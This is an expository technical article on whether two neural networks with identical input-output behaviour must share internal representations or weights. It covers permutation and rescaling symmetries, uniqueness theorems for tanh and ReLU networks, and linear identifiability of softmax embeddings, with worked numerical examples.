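# Whether input-output equivalence of two trained networks fixes their internal representations

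## What would it mean for two networks to be equivalent, or to share a representation?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. Along the way, it computes a series of intermediate lists of numbers. Two networks are input-output equivalent, or behaviourally equivalent, when they give the same output for every input in a stated set. How far this equivalence forces their intermediate numbers to agree is a question about what statisticians call identifiability. The question matters in practice because interpretability researchers try to explain a network by describing its intermediate numbers, and a description that fits one network may fail for another with the same behaviour.

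### Layers, activations and the readout

Most networks are chains of simpler functions called layers. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write a network with $L$ layers as $f = f^{(L)} \circ \cdots \circ f^{(1)}$, where each layer takes the previous layer's output vector and returns a new one. A typical layer multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, adds a fixed vector of biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number. The ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

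Each coordinate of the vector is a neuron, or unit, and its value for a given input is its activation. The whole vector is the network's representation of that input at that layer. Stacking the vectors for many inputs gives a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. When researchers ask whether two networks have similar representations, they usually compare two such tables.

Modern language models are transformers, whose layers share a running vector for each position in the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of interpretability methods by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes this "residual stream" as the sum of the initial vector and everything the layers so far have added to it.

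The last step converts a vector into probabilities. Write $f(x)$ for the final hidden vector of input $x$ (its embedding) and $g(y)$ for a vector attached to each possible output $y$ (its unembedding). Their dot product is a score called the logit, and the softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their total:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x) \cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x) \cdot g(y')\big)}$$

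With two possible outputs and logits of 2 and 0, the first output gets a probability of about 0.88. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) shows that this form covers ordinary image classifiers as well as language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

### Concepts as directions

Much interpretability work assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. In the classic example, which uses vectors for single words, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", so adding a fixed "male to female" vector to the vector for "king" gives a vector near the one for "queen". Under the linear representation hypothesis, which generalizes this idea, the component of an activation vector along a concept's direction measures how strongly the concept is present,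 and adding a multiple of that direction pushes the network's output towards the concept. Researchers find such directions with probes, which are small, usually linear functions trained to predict a property from the activations. A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to the activations to change the output.

The linear representation hypothesis holds for some concepts and fails for others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples such as days of the week, which some language models represent in a circle. It also describes a network trained on the board game Othello, in which linear probes told black pieces from white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but told "my piece" from "your piece" with 99 per cent accuracy. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a linear representation is well defined only if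 it specifies the model, layer, concept and dataset. They also separate two claims that are easily confused: that a probe can decode a concept from a layer, and that the rest of the network uses that concept.

### Four senses of the same behaviour

Saying that two networks behave the same can mean that they give equal outputs on every possible input, equal outputs on inputs drawn from some data distribution, nearly equal probabilities, or the same top answer. In practice, tests on trained models cannot establish equality on every possible input, and they can establish the others only statistically.

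*Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) calls two networks functionally equivalent if they give the same output on every possible input. Many of these inputs are of no practical interest, since most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise, as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out. A single input on which the outputs differ refutes equivalence, but testing can't feasibly confirm it because there are too many inputs to try. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are already about $10^{47}$ different texts of ten tokens. Confirming equivalence therefore requires a proof. Sometimes the proof is trivial, because someone made the second network from the first by a step known to leave the function unchanged. Otherwise a solver has to search the equations of both networks for a disagreement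 and show that none exists, and the computation this takes increases quickly as networks grow.

A weaker requirement is that the two networks give equal outputs on inputs from a stated distribution, such as the photographs people upload. If a million independent draws from that distribution turn up no disagreement, the rate of disagreement is below about three in a million with 95 per cent confidence. No finite sample can bring this bound to zero, and the bound doesn't apply to inputs from other distributions. Klabunde and colleagues warn that high agreement on one set of inputs may only mean that the inputs were easy, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to amplify the differences between models.

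Two separately trained models hardly ever agree exactly, so in practice we usually compare probabilities that are nearly equal. A test can estimate the average gap between them but not the largest one. Whether two probabilities count as nearly equal also depends on whether we measure their difference or their ratio. If one model gives a word a probability of 1 in 10,000 and another gives it 1 in 1,000,000, the difference is less than 0.0001 but the ratio is 100, and ratios of probabilities correspond to differences between logits. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) notes that approximate "equivalences" need not be transitive, so model A can be within the tolerance of B, and B within the tolerance of C, while A and C are outside it.

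Agreement on the top answer is the easiest to measure and constrains the least. A model that splits its probability 51 to 49 and a model that splits it 99 to 1 give the same top answer. (Equal benchmark scores are weaker still. Two classifiers that are each right 90 per cent of the time can disagree on 20 per cent of the questions.)

Equivalence also depends on which numbers count as the output. Networks with equal logits have equal softmax probabilities, but the converse fails because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) therefore treats the two cases separately. Its exact theorem assumes equal scores for every input in a set. The cleanest results in the field typically assume such equality, which no test of two independently trained models will find.

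### An invertible matrix between two layers

Even exact equality on every input leaves the hidden vectors open, and two lines of algebra are enough to see it. Take a network with two layers and no nonlinear function, so that the hidden vector is $h = W_1 x$ and the output is $y = W_2 W_1 x$. Choose any invertible matrix $A$, replace $W_1$ with $A W_1$, and replace $W_2$ with $W_2 A^{-1}$. Then

$$h' = A W_1 x = A h$$
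$$y' = W_2 A^{-1} A W_1 x = W_2 W_1 x = y$$

The hidden vector has changed, but the output is the same for every input. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) starts its analysis of two-layer linear networks from this observation.

A small case shows how much can change. Let the network add two numbers, with a first layer that copies them, so that $h = (x_1, x_2)$, and a readout of $(1, 1)$. For the input $(3, 4)$ the hidden vector is $(3, 4)$ and the output is 7. Now insert

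$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new hidden vector is $(7, 4)$, the new readout is $(1, 0)$, and the output is still 7. Neuron 1 now holds the sum, which no single neuron held in the first network. If a researcher sets neuron 2 to zero, the first network's output falls to 3, while the second's stays at 7. The experiment is sound in both cases, but it shows that neuron 2 contributes to the output only in the first network, even though nobody could tell the intact networks apart from their outputs.

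Rotating a hidden vector preserves the network's function only if the later layers are rewritten to compensate. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) stresses that feeding the rotated vector into unchanged later layers gives a different function.

A nonlinear function between the layers narrows the choice of $A$. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the next layer's weights cannot undo a general mixture of neurons, though they can compensate for swapping two neurons or multiplying one by a positive constant. Barez and colleagues therefore say that the hidden neurons inside such a block form a privileged basis, meaning that the individual axes have a computational role. The residual stream of a transformer has no such basis, so rotating it and changing the surrounding weights to match preserves the computation. The softmax readout allows any invertible $A$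 because there is no nonlinear function between $f(x)$ and $g(y)$. Multiplying every embedding by $A$ and every unembedding by the transpose of $A^{-1}$ leaves every logit unchanged.

### Degrees of sameness between two representations

Whether two networks share a representation depends on which differences between their vectors are ignored. The strictest criterion requires identical vectors, the loosest requires no relation between them, and each criterion in this range preserves different properties. Four properties are useful to track: what an individual neuron responds to, the cosine similarity of two inputs (the cosine of the angle between their vectors), what a linear probe can decode, and which inputs receive different vectors. If a layer gives two inputs the same vector, no later layer that works from that vector alone can distinguish them.

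| Relation between $h$ and $h'$ | Meaning of a single neuron | Cosine similarity | Linear decodability | Inputs kept distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Neurons reordered, each multiplied by a positive constant | Same after relabelling | Same only if the constants are all equal | Same | Same |
| Rotation or reflection, $h' = Qh$ | Generally lost | Same | Same | Same |
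| Invertible linear map, $h' = Ah$ | Generally lost | Generally lost | Same | Same |
| Invertible affine map, $h' = Ah + b$ | Generally lost | Generally lost | Same, if the probe has a constant term | Same |
| Any invertible map, $h' = \varphi(h)$ | Generally lost | Generally lost | Generally lost | Same |
| Unrelated | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The rows are not fully nested. Reordering neurons is a special case of a rotation or reflection, but stretching one neuron more than another is not, because it changes angles. The matrix $A$ of the adding network also changes angles. It sends the perpendicular vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, which raises their cosine similarity from 0 to about 0.71.

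Linear decodability survives all of this because a probe's weights can be adjusted to compensate. If a probe computes $w \cdot h$, then a probe with weights $(A^{-1})^{\top} w$ gives exactly the same score from $Ah$. This shows only that an equivalent probe exists. A probe fitted to limited data, with a penalty on large weights, may still do better in one set of coordinates than in the other. If the map is not affine, there may be no equivalent linear probe. For example, twisting a plane so that points further from the centre turn through a larger angle keeps all points distinct, but it turns a straight boundary between two classes into a spiral, which a linear probe cannot represent.

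Researchers disagree about which row is the right standard. Klabunde and colleagues recount an argument by Raghu and others for treating representations as the same if any invertible linear map relates them, because a linear layer placed directly afterwards could undo the map. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, preferred to allow only rotations, reflections and a common change of scale. They argue partly that training is sensitive to general linear maps, since gradient descent, the usual training method, learns faster along directions in which the data vary more, and networks from different random starting points develop similar large directions of variation. Raghu's argument seems to me to address which representations the function allows, while Kornblith's addresses which ones training tends to produce.

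Kornblith and colleagues also proved that when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, any two tables of activations with linearly independent rows meet the linear standard. A linear match on 1,000 inputs in a layer of 4,096 neurons is therefore no evidence of a shared representation. The "any invertible map" standard is even weaker, since any two layers that keep all the test inputs distinct meet it, even if one of them merely copies its input.

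### Identifiability

Statisticians call a model's parameters identifiable when the distribution the model produces determines them. Roeder and colleagues write this as $p_{\theta'} = p_{\theta^*} \Rightarrow \theta' = \theta^*$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. Neural networks are not identifiable in this sense, because swapping two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing connections changes the weights but not the function.

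The usual remedy is to require only identifiability up to a family of transformations, which means that any two networks with the same behaviour differ in the quantity of interest only by a member of that family. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), an entry in an online statistics notebook, says that data can at best identify the whole set of weight settings that produce one function, never a single setting. Behaviour might then fix a representation up to the transformations in any row of the table, down to the arbitrary invertible maps. For the final layer, Roeder and colleagues prove linear identifiability, meaning up to an invertible linear map, given sufficiently varied outputs.

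The answer matters for interpretability because different claims require different kinds of equivalence. "Unit 37 responds to this face" requires the kind in the second row of the table. According to the notebook, equivalent networks may exist in which no single unit responds to the face, and finding it in one unit was luck of the initialisation. "These two concepts have nearly perpendicular vectors" requires that the two networks' representations differ by at most a rotation. "A linear probe can detect this property here" holds for a behavioural twin whose representation is related to the original by any invertible affine map, although the probe must change with the coordinates, as Lee and Kondor explain. Without some such guarantee, the researcher has to test the claim again on the twin. The same issue arises for category-theoretic descriptions, which don't use coordinates.

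It also matters which layer a claim about representations refers to. Lee and colleagues note that the theorems behind the linear representation hypothesis apply to the last layer, while in experiments probing and steering tend to work best in the middle of the network. In one study of a 28-layer model, the best layer was the fifteenth.

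## When does the input-output function determine the weights?

A network's input and weights (including biases) determine its hidden activations, so two networks with equal weights have equal activations at every layer. The input-output function never fully determines the weights, because some changes to them cancel out in later layers. For some kinds of network, however, mathematicians have proved that a short list contains all such changes. Any two of these networks with the same function therefore differ only by changes on the list, and each neuron in one has a counterpart in the other whose activation is a constant multiple of its own.

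### Permutations, sign flips and rescalings

Suppose two hidden neurons have activations 5 and 2 for some input, and outgoing weights 3 and 4. Together they contribute $3 \cdot 5 + 4 \cdot 2 = 23$ to the next layer. If we swap the neurons, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the activations become 2 and 5 and the contribution is still 23. Such permutations leave the network's output unchanged whatever the nonlinear function.

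Other symmetries depend on the nonlinear function. Tanh is odd, meaning that $\tanh(-t) = -\tanh(t)$. A tanh neuron with incoming weight 2, bias 1 and outgoing weight 3 has activation $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$ at input 0, and contributes about 2.28. Reversing the signs of all three numbers changes the activation to −0.76 and leaves the contribution at 2.28.

A ReLU neuron with incoming weight 2, bias 1 and outgoing weight 3 has activation 3 at input 1, and contributes 9. If we double the incoming weight and the bias and halve the outgoing weight, the activation doubles to 6 and the contribution is still 9. Any positive factor works in place of 2. Tanh neurons don't allow this rescaling, since $\tanh(2t)$ is not generally $2\tanh(t)$, but they do allow sign flips, which ReLU neurons don't. Sign flips and reorderings give a tanh layer of ten neurons about 3.7 billion equivalent weight settings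 ($2^{10} \times 10!$), while rescaling gives a ReLU layer a continuous range of them.

Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, use a general test for such symmetries. An invertible matrix $A$ qualifies for a layer with activation function $\sigma$ if some invertible matrix $B$ satisfies $\sigma(Az) = B\sigma(z)$ for every vector $z$. If $\sigma$ is the identity, as in a deep linear network, every invertible matrix qualifies. For tanh, only permutation matrices, with or without sign flips, qualify.

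### Uniqueness for tanh networks

This test can confirm that a change to the weights preserves the function, but it can't rule out other ways for two networks to agree. Sussmann proved in 1992 that if two minimal tanh networks with one hidden layer have equal outputs on every input, they differ only by permutations and sign flips of their hidden neurons. A network is minimal if no network with fewer neurons computes the same function.

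The reason is that differently shifted and scaled copies of tanh are linearly independent. Consider networks with a single input, of the form

$$f(x) = \lambda_0 + \sum_j \lambda_j \tanh(\omega_j x + \theta_j)$$

If two of them compute the same function, subtracting one from the other gives a sum of tanh terms and a constant that is zero for every $x$. It remains to show that the terms can only cancel in pairs. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, do this by letting $x$ be a complex number. Tanh then has poles, which are points where its value goes to infinity, and the term with weight $\omega$ and bias $\theta$ has them at

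$$x = \frac{-\theta + i\pi(k + \tfrac{1}{2})}{\omega}, \qquad k = 0, \pm 1, \pm 2, \dots$$

These poles lie on a vertical line through $-\theta/\omega$, and the nearest ones are $\pi/(2|\omega|)$ from the real axis. That distance is about 0.79 for $\tanh(2x)$ and 1.57 for $\tanh(x)$, so no multiple of $\tanh(x)$ can cancel $\tanh(2x)$. In general, among terms whose poles lie on the same vertical line, a term with the largest $|\omega|$ has a pole closer to the real axis than any pole of a term with smaller $|\omega|$. Only another term on that line with the same $|\omega|$ can cancel this pole, and its weight and bias must be either the same or both negated. A minimal network can't contain two such neurons, because one neuron could replace both. The matching neuron must therefore be in the other network, and repeating the argument pairs the remaining neurons.

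Albertini and Sontag, in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, proved a similar theorem for recurrent networks. In one of their models, the hidden state $x$ starts at zero and changes according to $\dot{x} = -x + \sigma(Ax + Bu)$, where $u$ is the input signal and $Cx$ is the output. The input-output behaviour determines the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ up to permutations of the neurons and, if $\sigma$ is odd, sign flips. The theorem requires $\sigma$ to be smooth, with $\sigma(0) = \sigma''(0) = 0$, $\sigma'(0) \neq 0$, and $\sigma^{(q)}(0) \neq 0$ for some $q > 2$. It also excludes a set of weights of measure zero, which weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost surely avoid.

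Albertini and Sontag's one-neuron case shows why nonlinearity matters. Suppose that $c\,\sigma(bu) = c'\sigma(b'u)$ for every number $u$, and that $\sigma$ has nonzero first and third derivatives at zero. Differentiating once at zero gives $cb = c'b'$, and differentiating three times gives $cb^3 = c'b'^3$. If $cb$ is not zero, dividing one equation by the other gives $b^2 = b'^2$, so the two networks are identical or have both signs reversed. If $\sigma$ is linear, its third derivative is zero and only the product $cb$ matters, so the weights 1 and 2 give the same function as the weights 2 and 1. Albertini and Sontag point out that the general theory of nonlinear systems would yield only some smooth invertible map between the hidden states of two equivalent networks. The special form of a neural network restricts that map to relabelling neurons and flipping signs.

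In 1994, Charles Fefferman proved the first uniqueness theorem for networks with many layers. The input to a second-layer tanh neuron goes to infinity at a first-layer pole, so the neuron has infinitely many poles of its own clustered around that pole. Fefferman showed that the geometry of all these singular points determines the network's depth, the number of neurons in each layer, and the weights up to permutations and sign flips.

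His proof requires every weight and bias to be nonzero, and the biases within a layer to differ in absolute value. It also requires that the ratio between the weights from one neuron to any two neurons in the next layer not equal a fraction with a denominator up to $100D^2$, where $D$ is the number of neurons in that next layer. These conditions exclude only a set of measure zero, but that set contains many networks people use. Pruning sets some weights to zero, and storing a layer's weights as 8-bit integers with a common scale makes every ratio between them a fraction with a denominator of at most 128.

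Vlačić and Bölcskei's 2020 paper removes these conditions for tanh. Their theorem allows missing connections and connections that skip layers. Every hidden neuron must lead to some output, and no two neurons with the same inputs can have incoming weights and biases that are equal or exactly opposite. Any two such networks that compute the same function have the same wiring, and their weights differ at most by permutations and sign flips.

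### Clones and networks that output zero

Whatever the nonlinear function, a uniqueness theorem has to exclude clones, which *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities* (Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2019) defines as two neurons in a layer with the same bias and the same incoming weights. Clones always have equal activations, so only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output. For example, outgoing weights of 3 and 5 can become 1 and 7, or 100 and −92, without changing the output. No reordering of neurons turns one of these settings into another, so the weights are not unique even up to reordering.

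Excluding clones isn't always enough. The clipped ReLU, $\rho(t) = \min\{1, \max\{0, t\}\}$, rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Two steeper ramps, one after the other, make the same shape:

$$\rho(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho(2t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho(2t - 1)$$

At $t = 0.7$, for instance, the right-hand side is $0.5 + 0.2$. One neuron can therefore replace two that are not clones. Moving everything to one side gives three neurons whose combined output is always zero. Vlačić and Bölcskei attach these three neurons to the end of an arbitrary clone-free network with a single output. The extended network outputs zero for every input and still has no clones, whatever the earlier layers compute. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the hidden layers of such a network from the fact that it always outputs zero.

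The 2020 paper treats the three-neuron identity as a symmetry of the clipped ReLU, just as oddness is a symmetry of tanh, and allows any network to be rewritten using the identity. Such rewriting connects every pair of networks with the same function exactly when the only networks that output zero for every input are the empty network and those that rewriting can reduce to fewer neurons. Similarly, a linear map sends different vectors to different places exactly when it sends only the zero vector to zero.

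Tanh meets this condition, but the clipped ReLU doesn't. Clipping a number twice gives the same result as clipping it once, so $\rho(\rho(t)) - \rho(t) = 0$. The network that computes this difference has one neuron in each of two layers, and its output uses both. The identities combine only neurons that share inputs, so they can't shrink this network. The ordinary ReLU has the same property, and Vlačić and Bölcskei report irreducible zero networks for the leaky ReLU and the absolute value too. Networks with these activation functions can therefore compute the same function in ways that no symmetry of a single layer explains.

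Uniqueness also depends on the exact shape of the nonlinear function. The main theorem of the 2019 paper states that the clipped ReLU, like many other nonlinear functions, can be approximated arbitrarily closely by specially constructed ones for which excluding clones is enough to guarantee uniqueness. If two unrelated networks compute the same function with the clipped ReLU, replacing it with one of these approximations would make their outputs differ slightly, as the theorem requires, but the difference could be too small to measure.

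### Recovering ReLU weights from kinks

For ReLU networks, uniqueness theorems need further conditions on the weights. The proofs use the kinks where the flat pieces of the network's function meet. A kink appears where a neuron switches on or off, because the neuron starts or stops contributing to the slope. With two inputs, a first-layer neuron switches along the straight line $w \cdot x + b = 0$, whose position fixes $w$ and $b$ up to a common factor. A second-layer neuron's kinks follow straight segments that change direction where they cross a first-layer line. We can therefore find the kinks that run straight across the whole plane, assign them to the first layer, work out its weights, and repeat the process for the remaining layers.

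In *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023) consider two networks with the same number of layers and the same number of neurons in each layer, whose outputs agree on some region of inputs. They prove that if both networks meet four conditions, their weights match up to permutations and positive rescalings, so the networks also agree outside the region.

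The rows of each hidden layer's weight matrix must be linearly independent, which is impossible if a layer has more neurons than the one before it. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues show what can go wrong with a network that has two inputs and three hidden neurons:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2)$$

Reversing the signs of all the incoming weights leaves $f$ unchanged, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(-t) = \mathrm{ReLU}(t) - t$ and the three expressions in brackets add up to zero. But it changes the hidden layer substantially. For the inputs $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, the first network has the hidden vector $(2, 0, 0)$ both times, whereas the second has $(0, 0, 2)$ and $(0, 2, 0)$. For $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, the second network has the same hidden vector both times and the first has two different ones, so no invertible map of any kind can relate the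 two hidden layers.

Each neuron must also switch on or off somewhere inside the region where the outputs agree. For every positive $a$, the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + a) - a$ returns $x$ when $x$ is at least 1, so data from that range can't determine $a$.

A neuron's switch between off and on must also affect the network's output after passing through the later layers. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x + a) - 1 - a)$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ for every real input and every positive $a$, because the second neuron is off where the first one switches. At $x = 0$ the first neuron's activation is $a$, so it could be 1 in one network and 500 in another that computes the same function.

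Finally, the kinks from later layers must not include a complete straight line (a hyperplane in higher dimensions), since it could be mistaken for a kink from a first-layer neuron. With one input, every kink is a single point, so there is no way to tell which layer produced it. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give two networks with one neuron per layer that compute the same ramp between 0 and 1. The first neuron produces the kink at 0 in one network and the kink at 1 in the other.

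Rolnick and Kording (2020) had already found conditions under which the function determines even the number of layers and neurons. According to Bona-Pellissier and colleagues, this result allows layers to widen but assumes that the function is known on the whole input space. It also requires the kinks from each neuron to cross those from every neuron in the neighbouring layers, which they consider a strong condition. Rolnick and Kording also gave a practical algorithm that chooses inputs, observes the outputs, and approximately recovers the weights up to permutation and rescaling. Such methods could expose weights that companies want to keep secret.

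### From a symmetric function to symmetric layers

If a network's function determines its weights up to permutations and sign flips, a symmetry of the whole function constrains the weights. Suppose a tanh network classifies photographs and gives the same output for a photograph and its mirror image. Reflecting the incoming weights of every first-layer neuron from left to right produces a network that responds to each photograph as the original responds to its mirror image, so the two networks compute the same function. The reflected weights must therefore match the original ones up to reordering and sign flips. This means that, up to sign, every first-layer neuron either has a mirror-image partner in the layer or is its own mirror image.

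Shahverdi and colleagues proved a general version of this in January 2026. A function $f$ is equivariant under a group of transformations if $f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$ for every transformation $g$ in the group. For example, an ideal program for outlining objects is equivariant under rotation, since rotating the photograph rotates the outlines. They showed that if a network is equivariant and its weights are identifiable, each of its layers is equivariant too, for some action of the group on the hidden vectors. The proof absorbs $g$ into the first layer and its inverse into the last. This leaves the network's function unchanged, so identifiability implies a symmetry of each hidden layer. These symmetries combine in the same way as the original transformations. The theorem still holds with unused and duplicate neurons if the weights come from a smaller identifiable network in a suitable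 way.

To illustrate the theorem, Shahverdi and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR10, a collection of tiny photographs, with an added penalty for treating mirror images differently. The penalty applied to the outputs and did not directly constrain individual layers. When the first hidden layer used tanh, its 64 neurons included many mirror-image pairs, some with reversed signs, and neurons that were themselves symmetric. When it used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, the pattern was less clear, especially in a network trained to reproduce its input. Many neurons came in pairs with exactly opposite weights. The researchers explain this by the identity $\sigma(t) - \sigma(-t) = t$, which holds for both GELU and ReLU and lets a pair of neurons pass a number through unchanged. The tanh result is what the theorem would lead us to expect, but the evidence is a visual inspection of a few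 small networks, and their later layers used GELU, for which no general uniqueness theorem exists.

### Which trained networks meet the conditions?

Exact clones are unlikely after training from random starting weights, but near-clones make the weights almost as hard to determine. Suppose the activations of two neurons never differ by more than 0.0001. Adding 100 to one outgoing weight and subtracting 100 from the other then changes the output by at most 0.01. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite an extreme example of this instability, in which a sequence of networks has outputs ever closer to zero while all weight settings that produce them grow without limit. If a ReLU neuron stays off for all the data, its outgoing weights can also take any value without affecting the outputs on that data.

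The ReLU theorem of Bona-Pellissier and colleagues assumes that both networks have the same numbers of layers and neurons, so it doesn't apply to a small network trained to imitate a large one. The tanh theorem covers networks of different shapes, but it implies that they can't compute exactly the same function unless at least one has redundant neurons. ReLU networks of different depths can compute the same function even without such redundancy, as the double clipping example shows.

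These theorems all assume equal outputs on the whole input space or at least on an open region of it, which is a stronger condition than agreement on a dataset. In 2023 Bona-Pellissier and colleagues knew of no global uniqueness theorem for deep ReLU networks that used only finitely many inputs. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2022) gives a local test of whether any small change to a network's weights, apart from rescaling, leaves its outputs on a given list of inputs unchanged. Each output is a sum over the paths through the network, in which a path contributes the product of its weights if all its neurons are on. Small changes to the weights usually leave the same neurons on, so the test reduces to computing the ranks of certain matrices. It can show that a dataset is too small to determine the weights, but passing it doesn't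 rule out a very different network with the same outputs on the dataset.

These theorems mostly don't cover transformers. Shahverdi and colleagues leave out skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it and create the residual stream. They also describe identifiability as an open problem for deep networks with the usual softmax attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text. A proof exists for a simplified version with one attention head per layer and no softmax. Shahverdi and colleagues expect a similar result in general, but its list of symmetries would be longer than for tanh or ReLU neurons. The next step uses each head's output vector linearly, so the list would include every invertible matrix acting on that vector.

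## How much of the final layer do the outputs fix?

The final hidden vector is easier to infer than the weights, because the network turns it into output probabilities using only dot products and a softmax. We can work backwards from the probabilities without knowing how the network computed the vector.

### The linear identifiability theorem

Let $f(x)$ and $f'(x)$ be the $M$-dimensional embeddings of two models, and let $g_0(y) = g(y) - g(y_0)$ be the difference between the unembedding of $y$ and that of a fixed reference output $y_0$. A model meets the diversity condition if its embeddings and its unembedding differences each span the $M$-dimensional space.

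Roeder and colleagues proved that if two such models assign the same probability to every output for every input, some invertible matrix $A$ satisfies

$$f'(x) = A f(x), \qquad g'_0(y) = A^{-\top} g_0(y)$$

for all inputs and outputs, where $A^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse of $A$. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, restate the theorem and require the diversity condition of only one of the two models.

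The proof starts from log-odds. Dividing $p(y \mid x)$ by $p(y_0 \mid x)$ cancels the softmax denominator, which is the same for every output. Taking the logarithm gives

$$\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = f(x) \cdot g_0(y)$$

The two models have equal probabilities, so $f(x) \cdot g_0(y) = f'(x) \cdot g'_0(y)$ for every $x$ and $y$.

Now choose $M$ outputs whose difference vectors are linearly independent in the first model. Let these vectors be the columns of a matrix $L$, and let the second model's vectors for the same outputs be the columns of $L'$. The $M$ equations then combine into one:

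$$L^{\top} f(x) = L'^{\top} f'(x)$$

If $L'$ is invertible, multiplying both sides by $L'^{-\top}$ gives $f'(x) = A f(x)$ with $A = L'^{-\top} L^{\top}$. The first model's diversity implies that $L'$ is invertible, although Roeder and colleagues assume it. To see this, choose $M$ inputs whose embeddings under the first model are linearly independent, and let the columns of $F$ and $F'$ be the first and second models' embeddings of these inputs. Then $L^{\top} F = L'^{\top} F'$. The left side is a product of two invertible square matrices, so both square factors on the right are invertible.

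For the unembeddings, we substitute $f' = Af$ into the equality of dot products:

$$f(x) \cdot g_0(y) = A f(x) \cdot g'_0(y) = f(x) \cdot A^{\top} g'_0(y)$$

This holds for every embedding, and the embeddings span the space, so $g_0(y) = A^{\top} g'_0(y)$. That completes the proof.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose that an input has the embedding $f(x) = (2, 1)$ and that the three possible outputs have the unembeddings $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$. The logits are 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Now let

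$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{-\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new embedding is $(3, 1)$, and the new unembeddings are $(1, -1)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$. The logits are $3 - 1 = 2$, 1 and 0, the same as before. But the angle between the first two unembeddings has changed from 90 to 135 degrees, and the length of the first has grown from 1 to about 1.41.

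Angles between embeddings change too. In the original model, a second input has the embedding $(-1, 2)$, which is perpendicular to the first input's embedding. Its new embedding is $(1, 2)$, which is at 45 degrees to the first input's new embedding, $(3, 1)$. The second input's logits are −1, 2 and 0 in both models.

The example also shows why the theorem concerns differences between unembeddings. If we add $(5, 5)$ to all three unembeddings, every logit for a given input rises by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. But the third unembedding changes from $(0, 0)$ to $(5, 5)$, and no matrix maps the zero vector to a nonzero vector. An appendix by Roeder and colleagues omits this shift and relates the unembeddings themselves by a matrix, which is slightly too strong.

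### Equal scores and biases

Lee and Kondor prove a version for language models that give equal logits rather than equal probabilities. The two models can have any architecture, initialization and weights, as long as both end in a linear readout from vectors of the same width. If their logits agree on a set of inputs whose embeddings span the space, and both readout matrices have full rank, exactly one invertible matrix relates the embeddings. Equal logits rule out a common shift, so the matching transformation applies to the unembeddings themselves. The relation covers only the inputs in the set, so agreement on English text wouldn't constrain the embeddings of French text.

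Some readouts also add a bias to each logit, and these biases can cancel the effect of translating the hidden vectors. If we move every embedding in the second model of the example by $(10, 0)$, the vector $(3, 1)$ becomes $(13, 1)$ and the logits become 12, 1 and 0. A bias of −10 on the first output restores the original logits. To handle biases, Lee and Kondor append a constant 1 to every hidden vector and treat the bias as one more weight. The theorem then applies in $M + 1$ dimensions, and the original hidden vectors satisfy $f'(x) = A f(x) + b$.

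Two definitions of diversity differ when a constant 1 is appended to the embeddings. Nielsen and colleagues subtract a reference vector from the embeddings, as they do for the unembeddings. This subtraction turns the constant 1 into a zero, so the differences can never span all $M + 1$ dimensions. The proof above still works because it only needs the embeddings themselves to span the space.

### What equivalent models share

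Given the theorem, some claims about the final layer are also claims about behaviour. Suppose that the difference between the unembeddings of "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest". Then the log-odds formula implies that the log-odds between "easy" and "easiest" are a fixed multiple of those between "lucky" and "luckiest", whatever the preceding text. If the multiple is 1 and some text makes "easiest" seven times as likely as "easy", that text also makes "luckiest" seven times as likely as "lucky".

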